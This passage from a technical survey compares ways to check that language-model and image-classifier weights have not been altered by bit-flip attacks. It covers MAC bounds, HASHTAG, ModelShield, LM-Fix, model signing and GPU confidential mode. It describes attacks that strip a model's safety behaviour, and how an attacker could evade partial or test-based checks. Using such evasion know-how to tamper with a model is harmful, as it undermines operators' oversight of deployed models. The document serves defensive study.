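The attacker knows everything in this equation except H. At least one of the changes E1 to EL is not zero, so the equation is a nonzero polynomial equation in H of degree at most L, which has at most L solutions in a field. The mask s hides h(X) completely, so the tag gives no information about H, and all 2^128 values remain equally likely. The attack therefore succeeds with probability at most L/2^128.

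The four weights from the checksum example, 12, −7, 100 and 35, show this on a small scale. Take each weight as a block and compute modulo the prime 257:

h = 12·H⁴ − 7·H³ + 100·H² + 35·H

Flipping the sign bits of the first two weights changes them by −128 and +128, which leaves the plain sum and the XOR unchanged. It changes h by −128·H⁴ + 128·H³ = 128·H³·(1 − H), which is zero only if H is 0 or 1, so the check misses the change for 2 of the 257 possible secrets.

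One tag over 70 GB of weights covers about 4.4 billion blocks, so the block count L is close to 2^32 and the bound on the chance of forgery is 2^−96 per attempt. An attacker who made a million attempts per second for a century would have less than one chance in 10^13 of succeeding.

Poly1305, a MAC that runs fast on ordinary processors, applies the same idea modulo the prime 2^130 − 5. Bernstein (2005), in *The Poly1305-AES message-authentication code*, fixed some bits of the secret to speed up the arithmetic, which leaves 2^106 possible values. Because the tag keeps only 128 bits of a 130-bit result, up to eight differences can lead to the same tag. The bound is therefore 8L/2^106, or about 2^−71 for the 70 GB model. That is weaker than GMAC's bound but still far too small for any attacker to exploit. According to the documentation of lib1305, a Poly1305 software library, this guarantee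 depends only on the message length and the number of forgery attempts, not on the amount of computation. Bernstein's proof does assume that AES, which produces the masks, is secure. No comparable proof exists for SHA-256, whose security rests on decades of failed attempts to break it.

### Short polynomial tags

Polynomial MACs lose more from shortening than keyed hashes do. If the checker keeps only t bits of a GMAC tag, the bound rises to about L/2^t, so the length of the segment matters a great deal. A shortened HMAC tag is as hard to guess as a random number of the same length, whatever the size of the segment. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is then at most roughly:

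| MAC | 4,096-byte segment | 70 GB segment |
|---|---|---|
| HMAC-SHA-256, 64 bits kept | 2^−64 | 2^−64 |
| GMAC, 64 bits kept | 2^−56 | 2^−32 |
| GMAC, 96 bits kept | 2^−88 | 2^−64 |
| GMAC, all 128 bits | 2^−120 | 2^−96 |
| Poly1305, all 128 bits | 2^−95 | 2^−71 |

A successful forgery also lets the attacker narrow H down to at most L solutions of a known equation (more if the tag is shortened). Campagna et al. (2026), in *GCM-SST*, a proposal for a modified GCM, warn that the attacker can then recover H and forge as many tags as they like. They also cite work showing that attackers can nearly always tell whether a forgery succeeded. This seems likely on an inference server too, since an alarm or a reload interrupts service. An earlier version, the Internet Engineering Task Force's *GCM-SST* (IETF, 2025), says a short tag should keep its forgery chance near 1 in 2^length even after many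 attempts and after a success. HMAC comes close to this standard, but GMAC does not.

According to NIST's *Current Modes*, Ferguson raised the risks of short GCM tags in public comments while NIST was still drafting the standard. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) announces that the next revision will drop tags below 96 bits. An operator who has room for only 32 or 64 bits per segment should therefore use a truncated keyed hash instead of a truncated GMAC tag.

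### Nonces

The mask s has to be new for every segment. In practice, the checker derives it from its key and a nonce, a number used only once, which may be public. The GCM standard calls the nonce an initialization vector (IV).

Suppose a checker tags two different segments X and Y with the same nonce. Both tags then contain the same mask, and XORing them gives

T1 ⊕ T2 = h(X) ⊕ h(Y)

The mask cancels out, leaving an equation in H whose other terms the attacker knows. Solving it gives at most L candidates for H. Once the attacker has H, they can change any segment and compute the matching change to its tag, so the tags no longer protect the weights. This is why the GCM standard calls the uniqueness of nonces "almost as important as the secrecy of the key".

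If the MAC needs a nonce, the checker can use each weight segment's address, since no two segments share one. It should also draw a fresh random key each time a model is loaded. Otherwise, loading an updated model at the same addresses under the same key would repeat every nonce with different data, which is unsafe. Within a single load, the checker tags each segment once and afterwards only recomputes the tag over the same data, which reveals nothing new. Using addresses as nonces also binds each tag to its place, so an attacker cannot swap two segments together with their tags. HMAC needs no nonce, but the checker can get the same binding by hashing the address along with the weights.

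Random nonces are another option, but the GCM standard limits them to 2^32 tags per key, which a 70 GB model in 4,096-byte segments would reach after about 250 loads. Whichever nonces the operator uses, the checker must never write out a tag it has recomputed over suspect data, because that would be a second tag under an old nonce.

Bernstein also considers MACs of this family that need no nonces. If the attacker sees C tags and makes D attempts, and messages are at most L bytes long, the bound on the chance of forgery grows from D·L/2^106 to C·(C + D)·L/2^106. He did not trust that bound for very large numbers of messages. For one model with 17 million tags, each covering 4,096 bytes, it is about 2^−46, or one in 70 trillion. That would be acceptable for many operators if they change the key with every load.

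### If the tag itself stays secret

The mask is needed only to hide h(X) from someone who can read the tags. If the checker keeps its tags inside the processor, where the attacker can neither read nor write them, it can drop the mask and the nonce and store h(X). An altered segment X′ passes only if h(X′) = h(X), so H must again solve a polynomial equation of degree at most L. The attacker's chance of success is still at most L/2^128 per attempt, and the checker can use the same H for all segments. This check takes the least computation of the strong checks, since it needs one multiplication per 16 bytes and no encryption.

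This scheme leaves less room for mistakes, though. An attacker who reads a single stored value, for example through a side channel, obtains an equation for H, which breaks the scheme. If an unkeyed SHA-256 value were stored instead, leaking it would do no harm. NIST's standard approves the function h only as a component of GCM, so an operator bound to approved algorithms would have to use full GMAC.

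### What a digital signature adds

Anyone who can check a MAC can also make one, because both tasks use the same key. This is harmless when one machine tags and checks its own weights. It rules out MACs for distributing models, because any customer given the key could produce valid tags for altered models. Sönmez Turan and Brandão note that the assurance from a digital signature carries over to third parties, unlike that from a MAC, because customers need only the public key to check a signature.

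Since the developer signs a hash, checking a signature over 70 GB means hashing all 70 GB first. On one processor core, the signature arithmetic takes very roughly 50 microseconds for the common elliptic-curve schemes, while hashing a 4,096-byte segment at 2 GB per second takes about 2 microseconds. Checking one signature per segment would therefore add about 14 minutes of core time to the hashing in each pass over the model. The signatures, at 64 bytes each, would also need more than a gigabyte of memory.

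The machine needs to check the developer's signature only once, at load time, because the signature shows that a certain hash came from the developer, and that does not change while the server runs. The signature covers a list of segment hashes, so after checking it the machine only has to confirm that the weights still match the list. Unkeyed hashes are enough if the list fits inside the processor. Otherwise, the machine generates its own random key, checks each segment against the signed list while loading it, and writes a MAC beside the segment for later reads.

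## How well does hashing only the most sensitive layers work?

Checking a whole model requires reading all of its weights. An operator can reduce this work by checking only some layers, provided those layers carry most of the risk. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) does this for image classifiers on small embedded computers. It stores a layer fingerprint, a short hash of one layer's weights, for each of a few chosen layers and recomputes those fingerprints while the network processes each input. If a fingerprint differs from the stored one, HASHTAG raises an alarm and the user reloads the weights.

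In its original evaluation, HASHTAG detected every attack while hashing between one and five layers. But those attacks were not designed around which layers it hashed. An attacker who knows which layers are hashed can flip bits in the others, and recent work on language models suggests that damaging bits are easy to find there.

### The Pearson hash

HASHTAG computes its fingerprints with the Pearson hash, which Peter Pearson published in 1990. *For Limited Capability Processors … here’s the Pearson Hash* (2021) describes it as a method for processors with 8-bit registers, in devices that do not need a cryptographic hash. The user fills a table T with the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. Starting from a fixed value h(0), the checker then takes in the layer's bytes x(1) to x(N) one at a time:

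h(i) = T[h(i−1) ⊕ x(i)]

The last value, h(N), is the fingerprint. It is one byte long regardless of the layer's size. Users can get a longer fingerprint by repeating the process with other tables and joining the results.

The user also chooses a secret order in which the weights enter the hash. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume the attacker knows the network, its weights, the hash function and which layers HASHTAG checks, but not the order or the fingerprints, which stay in on-chip memory.

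In a toy version with two-bit weights, let T[0] = 2, T[1] = 0, T[2] = 3, T[3] = 1 and h(0) = 0. For the weights 1, 3, 2, the hash takes the values 0, 1, 1. If the first weight changes to 2, the values become 3, 2, 2. The final hash is then 2 instead of 1, so the check detects the change.

The hash always detects a change to a single byte, however many of its bits flip. Suppose only x(m) changes. Then h(m−1) stays the same, so h(m−1) ⊕ x(m) changes. The table contains each number exactly once, so h(m) changes too. After that, the original and altered computations take in the same bytes, and each step turns different values into different values, so the fingerprints differ.

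If a second byte x(n) also changes, the two computations can meet at that point. They do so only if the new value x′(n) satisfies

h′(n−1) ⊕ x′(n) = h(n−1) ⊕ x(n)

where h′ is the altered computation. Exactly one value of x′(n) works. In the toy example, the third weight would have to change from 2 to 1. With 8-bit weights, a byte has 255 possible wrong values, so a random second change hides the first with probability 1/255.

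For k changed bytes, let p(k) be the probability that the fingerprint stays the same. The last change can hide the others only if the two computations still differ when they reach it, so

p(k) = (1 − p(k−1)) / 255, with p(1) = 0

This settles at 1/256, or about 0.4%. Javaheripi and Koushanfar give the same figure, which they confirmed by altering 2 to 16 values in a stream of 1,000.

### Choosing the layers

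HASHTAG ranks layers by how much the network's error would grow if a weight in them changed sign. Measuring this directly for every weight would take far too long, so the method uses a first-order approximation. If L is the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) and the weight p changes to −p, the loss changes by about 2p · ∂L/∂p. Squaring this and dropping the constant gives the sensitivity score:

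S(p) = (p · ∂L/∂p)²

One backward pass through the network, as in training, produces the gradient ∂L/∂p for every weight. Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran it on 20 labelled images per class. They averaged the five highest weight scores in each layer to get the layer's score. They chose five because the standard attack, on average, flipped no more than about five bits in any one layer.

The score is calculated as if a sign flip changed a weight from p to −p, a weakness the paper does not mention. Flipping the sign bit of a weight with code 5 gives −123, not −5, so the calculation understates the change by a factor of 12.8 and the squared score by a factor of about 164. For a weight with code 100, it overstates the change as 200 steps instead of 128.

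Attackers prefer the weights that the score underrates. When Wang and colleagues searched language models for damaging flips, 149 of the 156 they selected changed the top bit of a weight close to zero. One of the two scores in their search multiplies the gradient by the change in the weight, which avoids underrating these weights. A HASHTAG user could do the same with no extra overhead.

The error may matter less for ranking whole layers than for ranking weights. On ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the attack flipped bits most often in layers 1 and 7, which also had the highest scores. However, the attack chooses bits using gradients of the same loss, so some agreement is to be expected.

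### What the tests showed

Javaheripi and Koushanfar tested HASHTAG by attacking six image classifiers with 8-bit weights, 50 times each. They used the standard attack of the time, progressive bit search, which in each round flips the bit that raises the loss most. Each run ended when the network did no better than random guessing. They counted a run as detected if at least one of HASHTAG's fingerprints changed.

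| Network | Layers | Average flips per attack | Layers hashed for 100% detection | Hashing time as share of CPU inference | Hashing time as share of GPU inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 11 | 90 | 1 | 0.007% | 0.09% |
| ResNet20 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.015% | 0.17% |
| AlexNet | 8 | 25 | 1 | 0.016% | 0.54% |
| ResNet18 | 21 | 8 | 2 | 0.003% | 0.35% |
| ResNet34 | 37 | 9 | 3 | 0.004% | 0.78% |
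| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 3 | 5 | 0.004% | 0.05% |

HASHTAG raised no false alarms, because unchanged weights always give the same hash. It stored 257 bytes per hashed layer (256 for the table and one for the fingerprint), or 1.3 KB for the five hashed layers of MobileNetV2. Fifty runs without a miss are still compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 6% at the 95% confidence level.

The last two columns are calculated from HASHTAG's measurements on one board, an NVIDIA Jetson TX2. Hashing took between 0.1 and 1.8 milliseconds. Running ResNet34 took 40.8 seconds on the CPU and 0.23 seconds on the GPU, so the same hashing time is 178 times as large a share of the GPU's running time. That share is still less than 1%, but the GPU figures are better for comparing HASHTAG with other schemes, since few people would run the network on the slower processor.

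Hashing one or two layers was often enough to detect the attacks because they needed many flips, and a single flip in a hashed layer reveals the attack. If an attacker ignores the check and each flip independently has probability c of landing in a hashed layer, all f flips miss those layers with probability (1 − c)^f. With c at 25%, an attack goes undetected 0.6% of the time with 18 flips, 42% with three and 75% with one. MobileNetV2, which collapsed after three flips, needed the most hashed layers.

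### Comparison with WED and RADAR

*Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators* (WED, 2020) had already proposed checking only the sensitive weights. WED encodes those weights and, according to Javaheripi and Koushanfar, trains a classifier to recognise an attack from them. It aims to tell deliberate bit flips from random ones that do little harm. The classifier can miss attacks, and it can also raise false alarms on unchanged weights, which a fingerprint comparison cannot. RADAR, the scheme of two-bit keyed sums described earlier, checks every layer.

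Javaheripi and Koushanfar set the three side by side, taking the other two schemes' best published results:

| Network | Scheme | Detection | False alarms | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | WED | 96% of attacked models | 12% | 47 KB |
| ResNet20 | RADAR | 97.5% of flips | 0% | 8.2 KB |
| ResNet20 | HASHTAG, 2 layers | 100% of attacked models | 0% | 0.5 KB |
| ResNet20 | HASHTAG, 8 layers | 100% of flips | 0% | 2.1 KB |
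| ResNet18 | RADAR | 96.2% of flips | 0% | 5.6 KB |
| ResNet18 | HASHTAG, 7 layers | 100% of flips | 0% | 1.8 KB |
| ResNet34 | WED | 100% of attacked models | 4% | 302 KB |
| ResNet34 | HASHTAG, 3 layers | 100% of attacked models | 0% | 0.8 KB |
| MobileNetV2 | WED | 100% of attacked models | 6% | 26 KB |
| MobileNetV2 | HASHTAG, 5 layers | 100% of attacked models | 0% | 1.3 KB |

HASHTAG clearly beats WED, with no false alarms and 20 to 400 times less storage. The comparison with RADAR is less fair. To match RADAR's way of counting, Javaheripi and Koushanfar hashed more layers until they had covered every flip the attack had made. HASHTAG's 100% score therefore describes one attack whose targets were already known. RADAR got its lower score while checking all layers, and that score would fall much less than HASHTAG's if the attacker targeted other layers.

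The HASHTAG paper also reports that HASHTAG runs 175 to 183 times faster than RADAR. The comparison uses each scheme's time as a percentage of inference time on its own processor, and HASHTAG's percentage is tiny partly because its CPU took 20.9 seconds to run ResNet18. Hashing seven layers took 0.01% of that, or roughly 2 milliseconds. That would be about 1% of the inference time on the board's GPU, compared with the 1.8% reported earlier for RADAR.

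### What the guarantee covers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar advertise a provable lower bound on detection and print it as (1/256)^a, where a is the number of layers in which the attacker changes more than one weight. This is the probability that the attack escapes. Detection is at least

1 − (1/256)^a

and only hashed layers count towards a. If the attacker also changes exactly one byte in any hashed layer, detection is certain. If the attacker changes nothing in the hashed layers, a is zero and the attack always escapes.

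The HASHTAG settings that gave 100% detection leave 19 of ResNet18's 21 layers and 48 of MobileNetV2's 53 layers unchecked. HASHTAG is meant to stop an attacker who knows which layers are unchecked, but the tests did not cover such an attacker, because the attack they used chose which bits to flip without taking HASHTAG into account.

HASHTAG's own results suggest that an attacker who avoids the hashed layers would often succeed. With three layers hashed, HASHTAG detected 96.2% of the attacks on MobileNetV2. In the remaining runs, the attack almost certainly destroyed the network's accuracy without changing its three most sensitive layers, although it was not designed to avoid them. An attacker who deliberately avoided them would presumably need to flip more bits, but nobody has measured how many for HASHTAG's choice of layers.

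The security argument for a hashed layer depends on keeping the order of the weights secret, but there may be few orders to choose from. The weights of a convolutional layer, the main type in image classifiers, form a block with four axes (two for the filter's height and width, two for the input and output channels). Javaheripi and Koushanfar's example goes through the axes in a chosen sequence, which allows only 4! = 24 orders. Most weights in a language model are in matrices with two axes, which allow only two orders. An attacker who knows the table T could try random changes to several bytes until one passes under both orders. This would take about 65,536 tries on average, which is a trivial search.

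An arbitrary shuffle of all the weights would be much harder to guess, but the processor would have to read memory in a scattered order, which is slow. Keeping the table secret is easier and takes no extra time, and there are 256! possible tables, about 10^507. With a secret table, a change to two or more bytes would pass about once in 255 attempts, whatever the attacker knows about the order. A one-byte fingerprint is still weak, for the reasons given earlier about short tags. Running the hash with several secret tables in turn would lengthen the fingerprint, but would take proportionally longer.

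Fingerprinting is also slow for large models. Each table lookup needs the result of the previous one, so a processor cannot split the work for one fingerprint across several cores. A lookup and an XOR take about five clock cycles on most processors, which limits a 3 GHz core to roughly 0.6 GB per second. A single feed-forward matrix of Llama 3.1 8B holds 59 million weights, and fingerprinting it would take about a tenth of a second. An operator can split the layer into segments and fingerprint each one separately, so that the cores can work in parallel. This also guarantees detection of any flip that is alone in its segment.

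*AccHashtag* (Javaheripi, Chang and Koushanfar, 2022) moves the hash to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. A dedicated core computes the fingerprints in parallel with inference, so hashing no longer takes processor time from the network. AccHashtag still hashes only the most vulnerable layers, so it also misses changes to the others.

### Do the rankings carry over to language models?

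HASHTAG's 2021 results come from small image classifiers under a 2019 attack. Two of the conditions behind these strong results no longer hold for newer attacks on language models. These attacks need very few bit flips, so a partial check has few chances to detect them, and they can target many parts of the model.

*SBFA*, the one-flip attack, found critical bits in various layers and several types of parameter. If the operator hashes layers that contain a quarter of those bits, an attacker who ignores the check and picks one of the bits at random escapes detection three times out of four. Wang and colleagues searched early, middle and late layers of nine models. They found fifteen blocks, spread from early to late layers, where an attack succeeded after the weights were reordered but failed with both the original order and a random one. The reordering keeps each weight in its layer, so it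 would not affect a ranking of layers, but it could make a ranking of smaller blocks useless.

Guo and colleagues' TFL attack, which plants a false answer to one question, searches within a range of layers set in advance. That range need not include a hashed layer. *SBFA* and TFL suggest that an attacker who knows the scheme would have plenty of alternatives to the hashed layers, although neither study tested an attack against a check that covers only some layers.

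The choice of sensitivity score also matters more than it did for image classifiers. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, protect part of a model with an error-correcting code and therefore also have to rank its layers. For random errors in language models they rank by the size of the weights. For attacks they switch to a score that multiplies weights by gradients, much like HASHTAG's, because size alone misses the small attention projections that attackers target. (These matrices help the model decide which earlier words bear on the current one.)

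In most of their experiments, Rahaman and colleagues protect 20% to 40% of the weights, far more than HASHTAG's one or two layers would suggest. On ResNet-18, the 1% of weights that do the most damage when corrupted are in layers that hold 24.8% of the model. Protecting those layers kept accuracy at 95.0% with 6% of the bits wrong, and protecting more of the model did not help. However, they put errors only in the protected layers, so their experiments show how well the code repairs errors but not whether an attacker could do as much damage in the other layers.

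*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) illustrates that a partial check that works well against one attack can fail against another that chooses bits differently. Its method identifies critical sign bits without using any data. Guarding the 1% of parameters that it ranked highest stopped progressive bit search on every model tested, and guarding 0.001% halved the damage to two image classifiers. But when the same method was used as an attack, it fully or largely bypassed the existing defences in the comparison.

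Ranking by layer also fits poorly with the cause of the worst failures in language models. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran 500 trials in which they flipped a random 0.03% of the weight bits in OPT-125M, a small language model. Most trials did little harm, but 26 pushed perplexity above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. They traced representative failures to single bits in weights that multiply the same input channel. Values in this channel reached about 6, while those around it mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero, so an error in one of its weights was amplified about 30 times as much as an error elsewhere. The weights for one channel are only a small part of a layer, and ranking has to identify them for whatever inputs the attacker targets.

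Liu and Chen also point to parameters that a check on ordinary weight matrices would miss. Attackers have targeted word embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers. They can also corrupt a quantization scale, which changes every weight that shares it. The weights of normalization layers, which keep values in a workable range, are another target. These small tables take little time to hash, so an operator has no good reason to leave them unchecked.

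Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, argue that sensitivity-guided protection works less well in language models because their structure and statistics differ from those of image classifiers. They do not test this claim, but later evidence mostly supports it. A partial check may still be worth running alongside a slower full check when a model is too large to check in full often. I would not rely on a partial check alone to defend a language model against a deliberate attack.

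### Checking every layer

Also in 2021, Guo, Liu and colleagues, in *ModelShield*, took the other route and hashed every layer. ModelShield verifies the weights after each inference and before the user receives the result. Their times on an NVIDIA 1080 Ti GPU, for one input image, show how much depends on the way the hash is organised:

| Network | Weights in largest layer | Inference | SHA-256 | xxHash | xxHash in a tree |
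|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 36,864 | 17.1 ms | 28.7 ms | 0.92 ms | 0.02 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280,000 | 19.5 ms | 74.3 ms | 12.5 ms | 0.19 ms |
| VGG-11 | 2,359,296 | 21.0 ms | 164.2 ms | 22.1 ms | 0.37 ms |

GPUs get their speed from running thousands of slow threads in parallel, but a hash computed as one sequential chain can use only one thread per layer. On VGG-11, SHA-256 took almost eight times as long as inference. Even xxHash, a fast non-cryptographic hash, doubled the total time.

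ModelShield's overhead is low mainly because it hashes each layer as a tree instead of a chain. A chain takes about n steps for a layer of n blocks. ModelShield cuts the layer into c chunks, hashes them in parallel in n/c − 1 steps, then hashes the c results in another c − 1 steps. The total is smallest when c = √n, at about 2√n steps. For a million blocks, that is roughly 2,000 steps instead of a million, if the GPU can run a thousand threads at once. With the tree, checking every layer added less than 2% to inference time, which weakens the case for checking only some layers, at least in networks of this size.

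ModelShield is fast, but its security argument is weaker. It stores unkeyed hashes beside the weights and relies on a limit of Rowhammer. According to Guo, Liu and their co-authors, all cells in one memory row flip in the same direction, so an attacker cannot write an arbitrary new hash. That limit does not apply to every fault, since the electromagnetic pulses in Wang and colleagues' experiment flipped bits in both directions about equally often. An attacker can also leave the stored hash alone and look for altered weights that match it. At the flip rates that GPUThor reached on an RTX A6000, VGG-11's largest layer would contain more than 200 flippable bits. The hash has only 64 bits, so matching changes must exist, and xxHash, unlike SHA-256, is not designed to make them hard to find.

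*Crossfire* (2025), a defence for graph neural networks (which process data such as molecules), hashes every weight matrix, so the defender doesn't have to guess which layers an attacker will choose. Each matrix gets a four-byte digest from Blake2b, a cryptographic hash. *Crossfire* runs finer checks only if a digest differs. These take less computation and locate the damage. It then repairs the weights and recomputes the digest to confirm the repair.

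### Testing the model instead of hashing it

LM-Fix (Tahmasivand et al.) tests the model's computation instead of hashing its weights. After each response, it gives the model a fixed test input, has it generate one token, and compares the numbers in the last layer with a stored copy. If they differ, some part of the computation has changed. The test uses the model's ordinary inference code, so it runs efficiently on a GPU. It can reveal errors in caches and arithmetic units that a hash of memory would miss.

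The price is that detection is no longer certain, even for one flip. Tahmasivand and colleagues injected 500,000 random single-bit flips into each of ten language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters:

| Length of test input | Single flips detected, lowest to highest model | Added inference time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 40 tokens | 81.0% to 99.6% | 0.6% to 1.5% |
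| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

The paper recommends a length of 200 tokens. Its summary reports detecting more than 94% of single bit flips, but at 200 tokens the detection rate is below 94% for five of the ten models. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits of a weight, and perplexity hardly changed when the team tested them. Hashing all layers would have caught every missed flip, but missing them seems acceptable if the faults are random.

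LM-Fix also detected every attack in a test on Llama 3.2 3B, which used two published methods of removing a model's safety behaviour with 5 to 25 flips. Neither method tries to evade a fixed test input. An attacker who knows that input could look for changes that don't affect the test result, which is easy in some parts of a model. A test of 200 tokens reads at most 200 rows of the input embedding table, which has about 128,000 rows in Llama 3.1 8B. A flip in any other row, such as that of a rare trigger word, would not change the result. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so a flip in a sub-network that the test input never reaches would also go undetected. Keeping the test input secret and changing it often would help, but the embedding table would still need its own hash.

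## Where do the trusted reference values, the key and the checking code come from?

Every check described so far compares the weights with something recorded earlier, such as a hash, a tag or the output of a test run. An attacker who can tamper with that record, learn the key or change the checking program can get altered weights past the check. The operator therefore needs an unbroken chain of trust from the model's developer to the bytes in memory.

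### Signing the files

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers all of a model's files with one signature. The signing program hashes each file, writes a manifest (a list of the files with their hashes) and signs it. Besides the weights, the manifest can include datasets, configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Signing the small files matters because a wrong tokenizer makes correct weights give wrong answers, and a check on the weights would not detect it. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's own files don't change. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* adds that the signing software supports SHA-256 and BLAKE2 and can hash a file whole or in pieces.

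The user also needs a reason to trust the public key. OMS supports a company's own certificates, self-signed certificates and bare keys, but Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore, a free signing service, as the default. The developer logs in through an account provider, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a short-lived key to that account, so nobody has to guard a private key for years.

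When checking such a signature, the user specifies which account and which provider to expect. This step is easy to get wrong, because an attacker can sign a model under their own account and the signature will be valid. Signatures on old releases also stay valid, so an operator who wants one particular version has to pin its hash as well as the developer's identity.

### Why the file's hash does not match memory

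The manifest covers the files as they are on disk, and few systems keep the same bytes in memory. The loader may change them in several ways:

- **Conversion and quantization.** A BF16 file stores the weight 0.010 in two bytes, 3C24 in hexadecimal. With a scale of 0.002, the 8-bit version is the single byte 05.
- **Sharding.** A large model needs several GPUs. If four of them share a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns by splitting the columns, each gets a quarter of every row. Its part then consists of 4,096 separate stretches of the file.
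- **Rearrangement.** Loaders often transpose matrices or join several into one so that the GPU can read them faster.
- **Padding.** The loader may extend each row to a convenient length. The extra bytes don't affect the model, but unless the loader sets them, they can differ at every start.

Any one of these changes gives an unrelated hash. The machine therefore has to record new reference values for the bytes it will actually use, and an attacker must not be able to interfere while it does so. A sound order is:

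1. The loader reads the files into protected memory, checks the signature on the manifest and compares each file's hash with the manifest.
2. It converts, quantizes and splits the weights, working from the copy that it has just hashed.
3. It sets the padding to zero and computes a reference value for each segment in its final layout.
4. It copies the segments to the GPU.
5. The checker computes tags from GPU memory and compares them with the reference values before the server accepts its first request.

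If the loader hashed the files and then read them from disk again, an attacker could replace them between the two reads. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, describe a similar gap when a CPU checks the weights and then sends them to a GPU.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters just as much. Copying the weights first and computing the reference values from GPU memory is simpler, but if a bit flipped during loading, the reference would include the error and every later check would miss it. Loading a large model can take minutes, which is long enough for an attack like GPUThor to flip bits.

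A faulty or malicious converter can produce wrong weights with matching reference values. An operator can run the conversion on two separate machines and compare the tags. This requires a converter that produces exactly the same bytes every time, which is easy for simple rounding but harder for methods that choose scales by running sample data through the model. Alternatively, the developer can do the conversion and sign hashes of the final layout. This suits a company that ships a model for one kind of machine, but not a public model that people run on everything from laptops to clusters.

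Many operators also load adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model for one client. Each adapter needs its own signature check and reference values, because the values for the base model don't cover it.

### Places for the reference values and the key

The machine needs to keep reference values where the attacker cannot change them. Keys and secret fingerprints must also be unreadable. The realistic options compare like this:

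| Place | What it protects against | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory | Rowhammer, probes on the memory wiring | little space, and software may not be able to reserve it |
| A CPU's protected virtual machine | the host's administrators and other tenants | the weights are on another chip |
| A GPU in confidential mode | the host, tampering on the link between CPU and GPU | bit flips in the GPU's own memory, hostile code in the same virtual machine |
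| Ordinary memory | programs without access rights | Rowhammer, anyone who controls the host |

On-chip memory is the most secure place to keep the reference values and the key, and RADAR and HASHTAG both assume that it is available. That is reasonable for an embedded board whose designer can set some of it aside, but harder to justify on a GPU. A GPU program's on-chip scratch space lasts only as long as its current task, and the caches hold copies of memory that the hardware can replace at any time. A GPU program therefore has no obvious place on the chip to keep a key for weeks.

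The CPU option relies on confidential computing, in which the processor isolates a virtual machine from the host that runs it (Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP). *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the memory controller encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key specific to that machine, so a hostile administrator cannot read it. The isolated virtual machine is therefore a good place for the loader, the MAC key and the reference values. However, the weights are in GPU memory, so either the CPU has to read them back, which is slow, or the GPU has to compute the tags, which means trusting the GPU.

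### What a GPU's confidential mode covers

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. On the H100, the mode reserves most of the GPU's memory (Gu and colleagues give 90% as an example) as a protected region that the host cannot read or write directly. Data can enter only through engines that decrypt it and check its AES-GCM tag. Both ends count the messages, so a replayed message fails the check. An operator who loads a model from a protected virtual machine thus has an authenticated path into GPU memory.

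Gu and colleagues tested the barrier from the host's side by reading all 4.2 million fields in the window through which a host reaches an H100's control registers. In normal mode, 7.94% of the fields returned a nonzero value, compared with only 0.02% (1,042 fields) in confidential mode. NVIDIA does not document what those 1,042 fields do, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain why they need to stay visible.

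Once the weights have arrived, the H100 protects them by access control alone. Gu and colleagues report that it doesn't encrypt its memory, because NVIDIA considers it impractical for an attacker to open the chip package and probe the memory inside. NVIDIA's documents are less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, mention keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories" without specifying which GPUs encrypt their memory. In its release notes of August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) describes encrypted traffic between the GPU and its memory chips only for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, and doesn't mention it in the entries for Hopper and the Blackwell B200.

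Encryption alone would not detect a bit flip. Detecting one requires a tag that the hardware checks on every read, and none of these documents describes such a tag for weights in GPU memory.

Confidential mode makes some Rowhammer attacks harder. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that each GPU belongs entirely to one virtual machine, so an attacker can't rent time on the same card, as the GPUHammer attacker does. The remaining threat is hostile code inside the virtual machine, for example if the operator lets customers run their own programs there. The white paper lists software attacks and "basic physical attacks" among the threats it covers, and excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service, but neither list mentions Rowhammer.

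Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it. This traffic mostly carries intermediate results, so altering it would change the model's answers without changing any weight.

Before sending any secrets to a GPU, the virtual machine asks it for an attestation report, a signed statement of its identity and condition. Gu and colleagues describe a report with 64 records, each holding the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration setting. The verifier compares these hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The report cannot cover the weights, because the virtual machine receives the model's decryption key only after attestation succeeds.

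NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* calls attestation "typically a one-time startup event". A bit that flips an hour later does not invalidate the report. An operator can use attestation to establish that the right firmware is running, but still needs a separate check on the weights. In NVIDIA's own test of a 397-billion-parameter model on eight-GPU Blackwell hardware, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%.

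### Are a few kilobytes too small to hit?

Javaheripi and Koushanfar claim that HASHTAG's secrets would be "still immune" to Rowhammer even in ordinary memory, because they take up less than 5 KB and so are hard to target. If true, this would be useful, since many machines have no secure memory to spare.

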